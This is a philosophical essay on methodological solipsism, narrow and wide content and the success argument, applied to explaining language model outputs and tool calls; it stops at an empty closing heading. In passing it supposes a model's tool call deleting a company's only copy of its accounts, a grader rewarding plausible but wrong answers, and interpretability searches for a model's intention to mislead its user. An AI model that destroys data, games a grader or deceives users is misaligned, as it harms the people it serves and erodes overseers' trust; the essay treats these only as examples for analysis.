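# Methodological Solipsism and the Explanation of Language Model Behavior

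## Internal role, reference and the question about language models

Methodological solipsism is the policy of explaining a system's behavior by its internal states alone, regardless of what those states refer to or whether they are true. The name recalls the old doctrine that nothing exists outside one's own mind, but the policy doesn't require believing it. A psychologist who follows the policy can believe in rain and still explain why a man picked up his umbrella using only what was going on inside him. Philosophers of mind developed the idea for human beings. It also applies, unusually literally, to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher with access to such a program can record all of its internal states and still have no settled view of what, if anything, they are about.

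### Internal role

A thought's internal role is its pattern of causes and effects, running from the senses at one end to bodily movement at the other. For example, drops on the window, drumming on the roof, or a friend who comes in wet can cause someone to think that it is raining. That thought leads to further thoughts, such as that the streets will be slippery or the washing will be soaked, and together with a wish to stay dry it leads the person to take an umbrella. Other things being equal, it also keeps the person from putting out the garden chairs.

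If the water is instead coming from a film crew's hose on the roof, the man's thought that it is raining is false. The thought has the same internal role as before, and he still takes his umbrella.

Philosophers usually call this "conceptual role" or "inferential role", and they exclude some of a thought's effects from it. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, gives the example of happy thoughts, which might strengthen a person's immune system, but that effect has no bearing on what the thoughts mean. Only effects that pass through reasoning and decision count, including those a thought would have had in different circumstances.

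How could anyone describe such a role without already mentioning meaning? An earlier and longer paper, Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, has a small worked example. Suppose the brain contains sentences in some inner code, and one of them is FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The arrow means "if … then" because of what the sentence does in company:

- Next to FELIX IS A CAT, it tends to produce FELIX IS AN ANIMAL.
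- Next to FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it tends to produce FELIX IS NOT A CAT, and to prevent FELIX IS A CAT.
- When the question comes up whether Felix is an animal, it tends to start a search for FELIX IS A CAT.

The description covers inscriptions and their causes and effects. No actual cat comes into it.

### Twin Earth

The best-known argument that such roles could not be the whole of meaning is a thought experiment in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975). Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth in nearly every respect, down to people who speak English. However, its lakes and rivers contain a different compound instead of H₂O, with a long formula that Putnam abbreviated to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell XYZ from water. It tastes the same and quenches thirst just as well.

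The story is set in 1750, when chemists on neither planet could have found the difference. Oscar₁ lives on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth, and the two men are duplicates in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Yet Oscar₁'s word "water" is true of H₂O, while Oscar₂'s is true of XYZ. Putnam reasons that a speaker who points to a glass and says "this is water" means to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and it may take a lot of science to discover which liquid that is. So two people can match perfectly on the inside while their words refer to different things. The point does not depend on a second planet. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly alike, yet his word "elm" was true only of elms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind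 and Language* recounts how Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon made the same point about beliefs, arguing that if the Oscars' words differ in what they refer to, so do the thoughts those words express.

The story lets us define two kinds of content. Narrow content is fixed by a system's internal states alone, so internal duplicates share it. Whatever the Oscars have in common when they think "water is wet" is narrow. Wide content depends partly on a system's surroundings or history, and it determines what the system's states refer to and when they are true. The Oscars differ in wide content. Philosophers fairly widely accept that wide content exists. Narrow content is disputed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* notes, partly because it cannot by itself be true or false. Jerry Fodor once accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction". Taking the color away from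 redness does not leave colorless redness, he argued, so we should not assume that meaning without its relation to the world is still a kind of meaning. Block thinks the dispute is verbal. He is willing to speak of a narrow determinant of meaning, provided everyone agrees that it exists and explains something.

Putnam introduced the name "methodological solipsism" when he distinguished narrow from wide psychological states. Jealousy in the ordinary sense is a wide state, because Ann cannot be jealous of Ben unless Ben exists. A narrow state presupposes the existence of nobody but the person who is in it. Methodological solipsism, as Putnam defined it, is the assumption that all psychological states properly so called are narrow. A psychologist who makes this assumption has to redefine jealousy as something Ann could feel toward a hallucination. Putnam thought this was worth doing only if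 narrow states had "a significant degree of causal closure," meaning that they interacted among themselves regularly enough for psychologists to state laws about them without looking outside the person. He thought three centuries of failed mentalistic psychology showed that they did not. Fodor took the opposite view in 1980 and defended the assumption as a research policy.

### The two-factor theory

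If duplicates can refer to different things, then internal role does not determine reference, and a theory of meaning that covers only internal role is incomplete. Two-factor theorists accept this and hold that meaning has an internal factor, which explains behavior, and an external factor, which determines reference and truth.

Block imagines that he and his Twin Earth duplicate each have their pants on fire and are standing next to a swimming pool full of what each calls water. Both jump in. One man's thought is about H₂O and the other's is about XYZ, but the same explanation covers both jumps because it doesn't depend on which liquid is in the pool. Whether a thought is true, however, can depend on what it refers to. Suppose two duplicate teenagers, one on each planet, think "Michael Jackson struts." Earth's Michael Jackson struts superbly, but his Twin Earth counterpart can't strut and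 has a stuntman do it for him. The girls buy the same tickets and have the same daydreams, yet the Twin Earth girl's thought is false, and nothing in either girl's head accounts for that difference.

Two thoughts can also have the same reference but different internal roles. Suppose Block has lost track of who he is and thinks "Ned Block is in danger of being run over." That thought concerns the same man as "I am in danger of being run over," and the same facts would make it true, but only the "I" thought is sure to make him leap aside. A psychologist who knew only the wide content would know that he believed somebody was in danger, but could not predict the leap. Block allows that wide content sometimes predicts better. If people avoid open spaces however they describe them to themselves, a psychologist can predict Fred's route home without knowing whether he thinks of the place as "that"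 or as "Copley Square." Block's claim for narrow content holds, in his words, "so long as information about the external world is ignored," and much of the later argument depends on that condition.

Theorists filled in the two factors differently. Hartry Field's version of 1977, as Block reports it, measured internal role by a thinker's conditional probabilities, the degrees of belief she would give one sentence on the supposition of another. Two sentences A and B have the same role just in case

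P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C.

So if some news would make a student more confident that Cicero orates but no more confident that Tully does, the two sentences have different roles for her, even though Cicero and Tully were the same man. The definition is exact, but it requires far more computation than a brain could do. Gilbert Harman calculated that thirty pieces of evidence already require about a billion such probabilities. Block adds that the scheme does not cover how a thinker comes up with a new hypothesis.

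In McGinn's 1982 version, the factors "must be mutually independent," as Toribio (1997) quotes him in *Twin Pleas*. On his account, a theory of truth in the style of the logician Alfred Tarski derives a sentence's truth conditions from what its parts refer to, while a separate theory, perhaps Field's, derives the sentence's role in thinking from the roles of its parts. McGinn accepted the awkward result that no single thing both has a truth value and moves the thinker to act. Toribio objects that a theory divided this way cannot explain why behavior generally succeeds, which is an early form of what this discussion will call the success argument.

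Brian Loar, whom Block also counts as a two-factor theorist, began with thought and left public language for later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* classifies his 1981 account as one on which words get their meaning from their users' mental states. Block's own 1986 version treats internal role as a causal role that stops at the skin. It also ties the two factors together more closely than McGinn did, because Block thinks that what duplicates share determines a function from surroundings to reference. On this view, a person with the same internal states refers to H₂O if raised on Earth and to XYZ if raised on Twin Earth. Harman preferred a single factor, with roles that extend into the world and include red things and actual dangers. Block replied that cutting Harman's roles off at the skin gives the two-factor theory again.

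### What a language model is, and what researchers explain about it

For a language model the place to cut is easier to find. The model is an artificial neural network, a mass of simple units joined by connections, each with a number attached, its weight. Training adjusts the weights. In ordinary use afterward they stay fixed. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the tokens in play at a given moment make up the context. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the process, the network turns each token into a list of numbers and then revises these lists layer after layer, mixing in information from other tokens. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. What comes out at the end is a probability for each possible next token given the ones before it:

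P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

After "To be or not to," the network might assign the highest probability to "be." Software selects a token, adds it to the context and runs the network again.

Internal duplicates of language models are routine, since anyone who has the file of weights can copy it, whereas Putnam had to imagine another planet to get duplicates of people. The causal closure that he doubted in human beings also holds for a model by construction. Apart from small irregularities in the hardware, the weights and the context fix the model's output probabilities, and the outside world can change those probabilities only by changing the weights or the context.

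Researchers who study models' behavior vary the context and record the output to find out what competence, or what shortcut, explains a pattern of successes and failures. A standard test gives a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is." If the model gives "are" the higher probability across many such sentences, it seems to be tracking the plural subject and not just the closest noun, which is singular. Interpretability researchers want to know which internal states produce the pattern. They may train a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen property (here, singular or plural) off the activations. They may also intervene on the activations, changing them to see what they cause. According to Millière and Buckner, Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022 by erasing the information about number, and the model got worse at making verbs agree.

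None of this shows that a model's states have any content. Block's definition of internal role required something that mediates between sensory inputs and behavioral outputs, and Millière and Buckner point out that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. They also think it unclear whether statistical patterns amount to inferential roles. Methodological solipsism requires less than this, because it can treat an activation's internal role as just the pattern of its causes and effects between input tokens and output tokens.

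### Output and outcome

A grammarian can use the rules of English to check whether "are" is the right verb after "The keys to the cabinet" without looking for any keys. Most of what people want from a model can't be checked this way, because it depends on the world. A model's output is what it produces, described without mention of the world, and the outcome is how that output fares in the world. Suppose a traveler asks a model for the last train home, and it replies, "The last train leaves at 22:47." The output is this string of tokens, which the weights and the context explain completely, at least in principle. Whether the sentence is true is an outcome. A tool call, the text a model writes to run other software, is also an output, while whether the traveler ends up with a seat is an outcome.

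If the railway changes its timetable on Sunday, the same model with the same context can produce the same string on Saturday and Monday but be right only on Saturday. The explanation of the output is the same on both days, so it cannot explain the difference in truth.

That is only half of the parallel with Twin Earth, since the reply concerned the same railway on both days and only the facts about it changed. Reference can also vary. Suppose two people, one in the north of England and the other in New South Wales, type "When does the last train leave Newcastle?" into identical copies of a model. The copies have the same weights and the same context, so they produce the same probabilities, but 22:47 may be the right answer for one traveler and the wrong one for the other.

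Several philosophers whom Millière and Buckner survey argue that a model's words refer because they descend from human words through the model's training text. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, for instance, treat models as a cultural technology whose sentences have derivative meaning, as the sentences in a library do. If that is right, "The last train leaves at 22:47" can be true or false whatever the activations behind it represent, if anything. But this view leaves open whether explaining why a model's answers about trains are mostly true, or why they went wrong on Monday, requires saying that some of its internal states are about trains.

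The question is whether explaining outcomes requires wide content or only an explanation of outputs plus something else. A strict methodological solipsist can answer that a science of models has to explain only outputs, not what happens on the railway. Defenders of the success argument hold that true representations explain why a system's actions achieve their ends, which would make wide content indispensable. A simpler proposal combines the internal explanation of the string "22:47" with the actual timetable and does not use content at all.

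## The case that internal roles are enough to explain behavior

The best-known defense of the strict solipsist's answer is Jerry Fodor's *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), which is about human minds. Fodor assumes, as he thought most cognitive psychologists did, that a person who thinks Marvin is melancholy stands in some relation to an inner representation that expresses that thought. On this view, believing, hoping and doubting that Marvin is melancholy are different relations to the same representation. Fodor then adds a stronger assumption, that thinking is a kind of computing.

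### The formality condition

A computer rearranges symbols according to their shapes, regardless of what the symbols stand for. If thinking is computing, then mental processes also respond only to the form of representations, not to their truth or reference. Fodor calls this restriction the formality condition.

Fodor couldn't say exactly what form was. Syntax is the obvious example, but he also wanted to count rotating a mental image as formal, and an image has no syntax in any obvious sense. So he settled for calling an operation formal if one can specify it without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. Block and Bromberger (1980), in *States' rights*, a commentary on the paper, pointed out that his arguments concerned only truth and reference, not meaning. Fodor answered that he hoped to remove meaning from the list, because inferential role together with a theory of truth and reference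 would supply every notion of content anyone needed. This is the two-factor theory again, though he admitted he had no argument for it.

The condition is vague, but it still excludes a lot from psychology. It allows a psychology of belief but not of knowledge, because knowing something requires it to be true. Strictly speaking, it also rules out a psychology of seeing, since people can't see what isn't there.

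Fodor pictures the mind as a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. He adds devices that act as its senses by writing on the tape from time to time. The machine's next step depends on what they write, but not on whether it is true. Given the same symbols, the machine would do the same things whether they accurately described its surroundings or were lies typed in by a demon.

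Fodor found a real case in a program by Terry Winograd, which conversed, more or less in English, about a small world of blocks. It could stack the blocks on request, report where they were, recall where they had been and make simple plans for moving them. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had arranged the computer's memory to hold whatever data it would have held if there had been blocks to perceive and move. Fodor called the program "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot." In his view all of its beliefs were false, and this made no difference to how it ran.

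When someone types "Who had the most wins by a National League pitcher since Dizzy Dean?" into Fodor's other machine, it prints "Robin Roberts, who won 28." Fodor agrees that Roberts won 28, but he denies that the machine has answered a question about baseball or referred to Roberts. The programmer can read the line as a statement about Roberts, but the machine has no access to that reading, which doesn't affect its computations. Philosophers who think that a model's words inherit their reference from human words could reject Fodor's claim about reference and still accept his claim about the computations.

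Fodor thought people differed from Winograd's program. When he thought that Roberts won 28, he was thinking about Roberts, presumably because of some causal relation between them. So in principle there could be both a science of formal processes and a science of how representations relate to the world. Fodor argued that psychologists need the first and are unlikely ever to get the second.

### Why the description in John's head matters

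Suppose John wants to meet the girl next door. On what philosophers call the opaque reading, he thinks of her as the girl next door and wants to meet her under that description. On the transparent reading, he wants to meet a particular girl who lives next door, whether or not he knows she lives there.

On the opaque reading of "John wants to meet the girl who lives next door," Fodor can make some mundane but reliable predictions. John is likely to say "I want to meet the girl who lives next door," and he is likely to call on his neighbor. On the transparent reading, Fodor can predict almost nothing, because John may believe that the girl he wants to meet is in Latvia. Similarly, Oedipus courts a woman when he thinks of her as "Jocasta" and blinds himself when he comes to think of her as "my Mum." Both descriptions pick out the same woman, so the reference of his thought can't explain the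 difference in what he does.

According to Fodor, opaque reports describe how a person represents things to himself, and these representations cause his behavior. The belief that the Morning Star is rising can lead someone to act differently from the belief that the Evening Star is rising, even though both names refer to Venus. Something inside the person has to differ, and Fodor thinks it must be the form of the representation. He conjectures that whenever a difference in content affects behavior, there is also a difference in form.

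Block and Bromberger doubted that thoughts with different contents must also differ in form. They imagined a mind with a single inner symbol, "bank," that it handles one way when the topic is money and another way when the topic is fishing, so that the content changes while the form stays the same. Fodor replied that he would count whatever else differs inside the mind as part of the form, and he conceded that this was a boring trick. Language models work much as Block and Bromberger imagined. The token "bank" starts out as the same list of numbers every time, but a few layers later a sentence about loans and a sentence about rivers produce different lists. The causes and effects are the same whether one calls this a single symbol in two states or two different symbols.

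Fodor also noticed a gap between "opaque" and "internal." Suppose Sam and Misha each believe "I'm ill," but only Sam is right. In ordinary speech we might say that they have the same belief or that they have different ones. Fodor thinks psychologists need a scheme on which the two men share a belief, because otherwise they can't explain why both men do the same things. He recommends also keeping the ordinary scheme to track truth. The psychological scheme sorts beliefs by what this discussion calls narrow content. The example of John doesn't establish that scheme, which Fodor adopts because it explains behavior.

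Fodor suspected that the formality condition was more than a good policy, and that there was something incoherent about denying it. He offered a sketch of an argument, which compares two rules:

- If it's the case that P, do such and such.
- If you believe it's the case that P, do such and such.

The rules differ, since a person who falsely believes P and acts on it has followed the rule about belief and broken the rule about fact. But anyone trying to follow either rule would have to do the same things. Once she has done everything she can to find out whether P, she has no further way to check that her belief is true. Telling her to act on P itself, whatever she believes, gives her a goal but no method for reaching it.

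The same goes for a model whose instructions include "Give the departure time only if the timetable is current." Even if it can look up the railway's website, it acts on the search result, which is one more piece of context, and not on the timetable itself.

### Waiting for the other sciences

Fodor argues that a psychology of how thoughts relate to the world would depend on other sciences to describe what the thoughts are about. Suppose a psychologist wants a law that states when a thought is about salt. It would say that a thought is about salt if the thinker stands in relation R to a certain substance, and the psychologist would have to name the substance. Fodor argues that "salt" won't do, because laws of nature don't mention salt as such. "NaCl" might do, but that description comes from chemists. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield had made the same point in 1933. He thought that chemistry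 allows us to define "salt," but that we have no precise way of defining "love" or "hate."

Unlike salt, most things, including love and pencils, have no description that figures in the laws of any science. According to Fodor, psychologists in this tradition always said they would specify the stimulus in physical terms, but sensibly never did. Some said that pencils are discriminative stimuli for the utterance of "pencil," where common sense would say that "pencil" refers to pencils. A real science of such relations would need the results of all the other sciences, so Fodor thought it would have to wait until they were finished. A psychologist who studies only internal states needs just the descriptions that thinkers have in mind, and those are available now.

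This is the weakest part of Fodor's case. It counts against general laws of reference in the vocabulary of physics or chemistry, but not against using ordinary facts. Fodor himself allows that a semanticist can say "'salt' refers to whatever it refers to" and continue working. Someone who wants to know why a model's answers about trains are usually right needs a copy of the timetable but doesn't need a physicist's definition of a train.

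### Replicas and causal powers

In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978), Stephen Stich proposes a similar policy without assuming that thinking is computing. He imagines atom-for-atom replicas of people. His "principle of psychological autonomy" limits explanations of behavior to properties that a person shares with every replica. This excludes the person's past as well as their surroundings, because a replica may be only a minute old.

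Stich gives the example of Jones, who writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. Jones may know this, or he may believe it without knowing it because the person who told him was only guessing. He writes the same answer either way. Stich concludes that "what knowledge adds to belief is psychologically irrelevant."

Stephen Stich's *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) develops the replacement argument. If a replica took a person's place, it would behave just as the person would have. Psychologists want to explain behavior, so any difference between the two is irrelevant to psychology.

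Stich used the principle against ordinary talk of belief. He believes that he has tasted a Château d'Yquem 1962, and his brand-new replica believes the same of itself, but falsely. Stich also imagines being frozen, shipped to Iceland and thawed a century or two later. He still believes, now falsely, that it is the twentieth century and that there are strawberry farms nearby. Similarly, a model's weights stay fixed after training while the world changes. In a third case, Stich's ancestor believes a story that lizards dissolve in water. The story is false on Earth, but the ancestor's Twin Earth duplicate has heard the same story and is right, because some lizards there dissolve in XYZ.

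In each case the internal states are the same but the beliefs differ in truth value. Stich assumes that a true belief and a false one can't be the same belief, and concludes that beliefs like these can't be used to explain behavior. The assumption is questionable, because if Jones and Smith each expect to win the next presidential election, it is natural enough to say they believe the same thing. Stich conceded this in an appendix and relied instead on theories that treat a belief as a relation to something abstract, such as a proposition, that has its own truth value.

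Stich's *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, reprinted in his 2011 collected papers, sorts the replies to his argument. Some critics denied that psychologists must restrict themselves to what replicas share, and others denied that the replicas' beliefs differ. Defenders of narrow content accepted both of Stich's premises but held that psychologists could use narrow content instead. Stich preferred to drop content altogether.

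In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor defended a similar conclusion with a general claim about science. He held that scientists classify things by their causal powers, and that a brain state's causal powers depend on its local physical makeup. Physically identical brain states therefore have the same causal powers, and psychologists should classify them together. Egan's *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (1991) describes Fodor's example of a bad classification, in which every particle in the universe is an "H-particle" while his dime is heads up and a "T-particle" while it is tails up. Turning the dime over reclassifies every particle without changing what any of them can do, so physicists should ignore the distinction.

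Fodor accepted that science can use some relational properties. Being a planet depends on a body's relation to a star, but it also affects the body's path and therefore what it can bump into, so astronomers are right to use it.

The obvious objection is that Twin Earth thoughts do have different effects. If someone asks each Oscar to get water, one comes back with H₂O and the other with XYZ. Fodor replies that we should compare causal powers across contexts, not within them. If one person lifts a chair and another fails to lift a chair nailed to the floor, we haven't learned who is stronger. The Oscars have the same causal powers by this test, since each would have fetched XYZ on Twin Earth.

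That seems right for muscles, but whether it is right for psychology depends on whether psychologists classify things the way chemists do. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery differ only in where they came from, which matters to an economist but not to a chemist. Fodor needs a reason to think psychology resembles chemistry in this respect, and his general claim about science doesn't provide one.

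### The screening-off argument

For language models, part of the case no longer needs thought experiments. Write θ for a model's weights, c for its context and x for a possible next token. The network computes a fixed function f, which gives each token a probability:

p(x | c, θ) = f(x; c, θ).

Let w be any further fact about the world, such as the railway's timetable, the location of the server, or whether Robin Roberts ever existed. The function takes only c and θ as inputs, so there is nowhere for w to enter. Assume also that the software selects tokens using random numbers that have nothing to do with w. Then

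p(x | c, θ, w) = p(x | c, θ).

Statisticians say that c and θ "screen off" w from x. Once we know the weights and the context, learning w doesn't change the probability of any token. The result extends to a whole reply, because each token joins the context before the network computes the next one:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | c, θ, w) = p(x₁ | c, θ) × p(x₂ | c, x₁, θ) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, θ).

The right-hand side does not include w. It also does not include the training history, including whatever history connects the model's word "water" with H₂O. So if two systems have the same weights and context, a difference in their wide content does not affect their outputs.

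Eugene Charniak, a computer scientist who also commented on Fodor's paper, made nearly the same point in 1980. He imagined a program connected to a TV camera that could name pencils and, eventually, navigate Boston traffic. Then he imagined someone secretly replacing the camera's signals with those of a banana while a person held up a picture of food lines from the Great Depression. The program would respond as if it were seeing a banana. Charniak concluded that a theory of how thoughts relate to the world could have no empirical consequences beyond those of the formal theory. The derivation supports his conclusion as it applies to outputs.

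It has limits, however. Screening off is not the same as irrelevance, because the world shapes θ through training and c through inputs. Suppose a travel app runs on one of two versions of a model. Asked about the last train, the old version answers "22:47" with probability 0.9. The new version, trained after the timetable changed, gives that answer with probability 0.1. Before the change only the old version exists. After it, the app is equally likely to be running either one. If we don't know which version is running, we should expect "22:47" with probability 0.9 before the change and

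0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

after it. So the timetable does help us predict the output. It helps only by telling us something about the weights, though, and once we know which version is running it adds nothing. In general,

p(x | w) = Σ p(x | c, θ) p(c, θ | w),

where the sum runs over possible contexts and weights, and w affects only the last factor.

The result also does not apply to outcomes. The probability that a reply is true is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that are true given w. When the railway changed its timetable, the probability that the old version gives "22:47" and is right fell from 0.9 to zero.

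The argument also applies to people. Given the complete physical state of a human brain, facts about the rest of the world don't help predict what the brain does next, at least until something arrives from outside. If wide content still helps explain what people do, the argument alone can't show that it doesn't help explain what models do.

Nobody understands a model's reply by reading through billions of weights. A usable explanation leaves out most of the numbers and groups the rest, and the best way of grouping them might refer to content. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, distinguishes the claim that psychological laws refer only to the formal properties of representations from the claim that the mechanisms implementing those laws are formal. Fodor came to hold that the laws refer to content but the mechanisms are formal. He compared this with height. Tall parents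 tend to have tall children, but the genetic mechanism can be described without referring to tallness. Devitt thinks this compromise fails for people. In any case, the screening-off argument is about mechanisms, so it doesn't establish whether the most useful generalizations about models will refer to content.

Maloney (1985), in *Methodological Solipsism Reconsidered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, goes further, arguing that computational psychologists need semantics even to sort thoughts into kinds, because semantics helps determine which computational relations hold among them. Maloney's objection doesn't apply to listing a model's activations, which can be done without semantics, but it does apply to deciding which activations count as the same thought.

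### Narrow content in interpretability

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. His long-term aim is "thought logging," a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. A list of active concepts wouldn't be enough, because researchers who find that *kill* and *humans* are active still don't know whether the system is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans."

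Chalmers considers the objection that we could predict everything a system does from facts about its algorithm, perhaps together with its interactions with the environment. He accepts that this may be possible in principle, and even that algorithmic explanations will often predict better. But he thinks that people might not be able to follow such an explanation, that it wouldn't explain why the system acted as it did, and that it could miss generalizations. He therefore wants both algorithmic explanations and explanations in terms of attitudes. A solipsist can agree with all of this, provided the attitudes have narrow content.

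Chalmers then considers externalism, the view that content is wide. If a system represents water only when it has the right causal connection to water, researchers can't tell what it believes from a complete record of its activations alone. Chalmers suggests three responses. Researchers could include facts about the environment in what they interpret, though it may be hard to say in advance which facts, and some may be unknown. They could restrict themselves to narrow content, which he thinks may be enough for many purposes in interpretability. Or they could combine the two, using environmental facts when they have them and otherwise replacing a word like "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here."

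How much researchers can learn from internal roles depends on what they want to know. They can look for a model's intention to mislead its user without first establishing who the user is, but to find out whether the model's beliefs are true, they need to know what the beliefs are about.

The descriptions also work less well for models than for people, because they depend on words like "here." A person on Earth is in one place, where the lakes contain one clear liquid. But for the two copies that answered travelers in England and New South Wales, "the Newcastle around here" has no obvious referent, since the data center that runs them may be in neither country. A researcher could say "the Newcastle that the user means," but she would then have to find the user to know which Newcastle that is.

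Chalmers calls it "tricky" whether the attitudes of a pure language model are mainly about words or also about the world. He thinks such models can at least represent some of the world's structure.

### What counts as behavior

Everything so far assumes that internal duplicates behave alike, and whether they do depends on how we describe behavior. Stich's ancestor and his Twin Earth duplicate both dip a lizard in the local liquid, but one dissolves the lizard and the other only wets it. If dissolving a lizard counts as behavior, the two men behave differently.

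Stich dealt with this in his 1983 book using the example of an industrial robot performing its millionth weld. A new, identical robot could make the same movements and join the same pieces of metal, but that would be its first weld. We wouldn't expect an account of how the robots work to explain why the older robot's weld was its millionth, since that depends on how many welds it had done before.

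Fodor had made the same move in a footnote about *Pride and Prejudice*. When Elizabeth is rude to Darcy, she is also insulting the man she will eventually marry. A theory of what goes on in her mind might explain the rudeness, but surely not the insult to a future husband. Fodor says that psychologists need a proprietary sense of "behavior" because nobody can explain everything under every description. He says it is an empirical question which descriptions bring out the regularities between behavior and its causes, and he bets on "some of the descriptions under which it is intentional," so he doesn't mean bare muscle movements.

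Such a vocabulary is hard to stick to. Fodor's prediction that John will utter certain words fits it, but his prediction that John will call on his neighbor depends on John's being right about where she lives. Another commentator in 1980 pointed out that even "moving a hand" presupposes a hand, since a man who has lost his hands without knowing it could still want to wave. If the policy excludes everything that his mental states don't guarantee, the boundary of the person moves inward from the skin toward the brain.

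A model's tool call is a good test of Fodor's reply. Suppose an office manager asks a model to free some disk space, and the model writes delete_file("/backups/march.zip"). On one company's server this file is a spare copy, while on another's it is the only copy of the accounts. The two models have the same weights and context, including the list of file names, and they produce the same call, but only the second company loses its accounts.

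The proprietary description works better for language models than it ever did for people. A model's behavior is the string it produces. Engineers have already fixed the point at which the model's text ends and other software begins to act on it, so the boundary of behavior doesn't shrink inward, as it can shrink toward the brain in a person. "Deleted the only copy of the accounts" is like "insulted her future husband" in that both descriptions depend on facts outside the agent. No account of the model's internal states could explain why the call fits that description on one server and not on the other.

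The description "deleted a backup" is a harder case. The model could have done the same job with a shell command or a few lines of Python, which look little like the original call. A researcher who wants to say that the model deletes old backups whenever space runs low has to group these strings together. A solipsist can group them by the tool documentation in the context. Duplicates share that text, so the classification remains internal, but it matches what happens to the files only if the documentation is accurate. If a programmer has quietly changed delete_file so that it moves files to an archive, the solipsist still classifies the model's calls as deletions even though every file survives.

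Tool calls also produce replies from a server, such as "file deleted" or "permission denied," which become part of the context for what the model writes next. The screening-off result still holds at each step, given the replies so far. But for a task with twenty calls, the internal explanation covers each step separately, and the model's weights don't determine what the server does between steps.

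Fodor's own test is whether a description brings out regularities. Elizabeth's later marriage has no bearing on her rudeness, so the description "insulting her future husband" fails the test. But suppose a model frees the disk space without losing anything important in 95 offices out of 100, using different commands on different files each time. That is a regularity, and we can state it only by mentioning what happened to the files. A solipsist can explain each office's result separately by combining the model's output string with the facts about that server. A defender of the success argument will reply that this doesn't explain why the commands so often suit the servers.

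## The case that explaining success requires wide content

Philosophers who defend the success argument think that the model's commands suited the servers in 95 out of 100 offices because the model usually represents the servers correctly.

### The success argument

The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey's example, in *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), of a chicken that stops eating a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. We can say the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous and wastes a meal if they aren't. Ramsey suggested that if actions are useful when p is the case and not otherwise, we could call those actions a belief that p. The belief would then be true exactly when the actions are useful. He meant this for simple cases,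 and gave a different account of beliefs that people express in words.

Half a century later, in the lectures published as *Meaning and the Moral Sciences* (1978), Putnam separated two questions that philosophers had conflated. An account of how speakers use their words can explain what understanding a language consists in, but we need truth and reference to explain why people who use language this way so often get what they want. In 1990 J. T. Whyte developed Ramsey's remark into a general theory, success semantics, on which a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on the belief satisfy the desires that motivate them.

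Put together, these ideas give the following argument:

1. A system's actions regularly achieve their ends, across many different ends and circumstances.
2. Each action comes from internal states, and some condition in the world guarantees that actions from those states achieve their ends.
3. That condition is the truth condition of the states.
4. So the actions regularly succeed because the states behind them are regularly true.
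5. Internal duplicates can have states with different truth conditions, as on Twin Earth, so truth conditions belong to wide content.
6. So explaining the regular success requires wide content.

Suppose a model can book tickets and edit calendars, and a single internal state, s, lies behind everything it does about the last train to Leeds. Three people ask it for help:

- A traveler wants to get home to Leeds tonight, and the model books the 22:47. This works if there is a 22:47, whether or not another train leaves later.
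- A railway enthusiast wants to ride the last train of the day, and the model again books the 22:47. This works only if no train leaves later.
- A station manager wants the cleaners to start as soon as the last train has gone, and the model books them for 22:50.

Judging by the traveler's request alone, s might mean only that some train leaves at 22:47. But the condition that guarantees success for all three is that the last train leaves at 22:47, so that is what s represents on Whyte's theory.

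Now suppose the railway moves the last train to 22:15. The traveler is stranded, the enthusiast has a ticket for a train that doesn't run, and the station stays dirty for an extra half hour. The three tool calls have little in common as strings. But a researcher who says that s represents the last train as leaving at 22:47 can explain all three failures, as well as the three successes before the change. She can also predict that giving the model the new timetable will fix all three failures. Whether she needs content to do this is disputed, since she might be able to give the same explanations and predictions by citing only s and the timetable.

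Whyte's theory also needs desires, and it isn't clear that a model has any. In the example, the users supply the goals. Whyte wanted to explain desires without presupposing beliefs, so he started with basic desires. He proposed that a basic desire is satisfied by whatever makes it go away and makes the agent more likely to repeat the actions that led to this. Imitation cherries could do this for someone who wants real cherries but can't tell the difference, so he added that the thing desired must go on having this effect however much her perception improves. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't say which changes are improvements until we know what she wants.

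Reinforcement learning resembles Whyte's basic case because the training software strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Imitations cause the same problem here, because a grader who can't tell a correct departure time from a plausible one will reward both.

Premise 2 also has a problem. Robert Brandom pointed out that a true belief hardly ever guarantees success. The traveler may be right that the last train leaves at 22:47 and still miss it because his taxi breaks down. Unless s somehow also represents that taxis are working, its truth does not guarantee that he will catch the train. Several philosophers have revised the theory to deal with such objections, but *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas 2018) argues that the revised versions fail too.

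The success argument can use a weaker premise, that true states make success much more likely. This is enough to explain a success rate of 95 out of 100. But many conditions make success more likely, including working taxis, so we can no longer use the premise to determine which of them s represents. A defender who adopts it needs another account of how states get their content.

### Whether truth can be a cause

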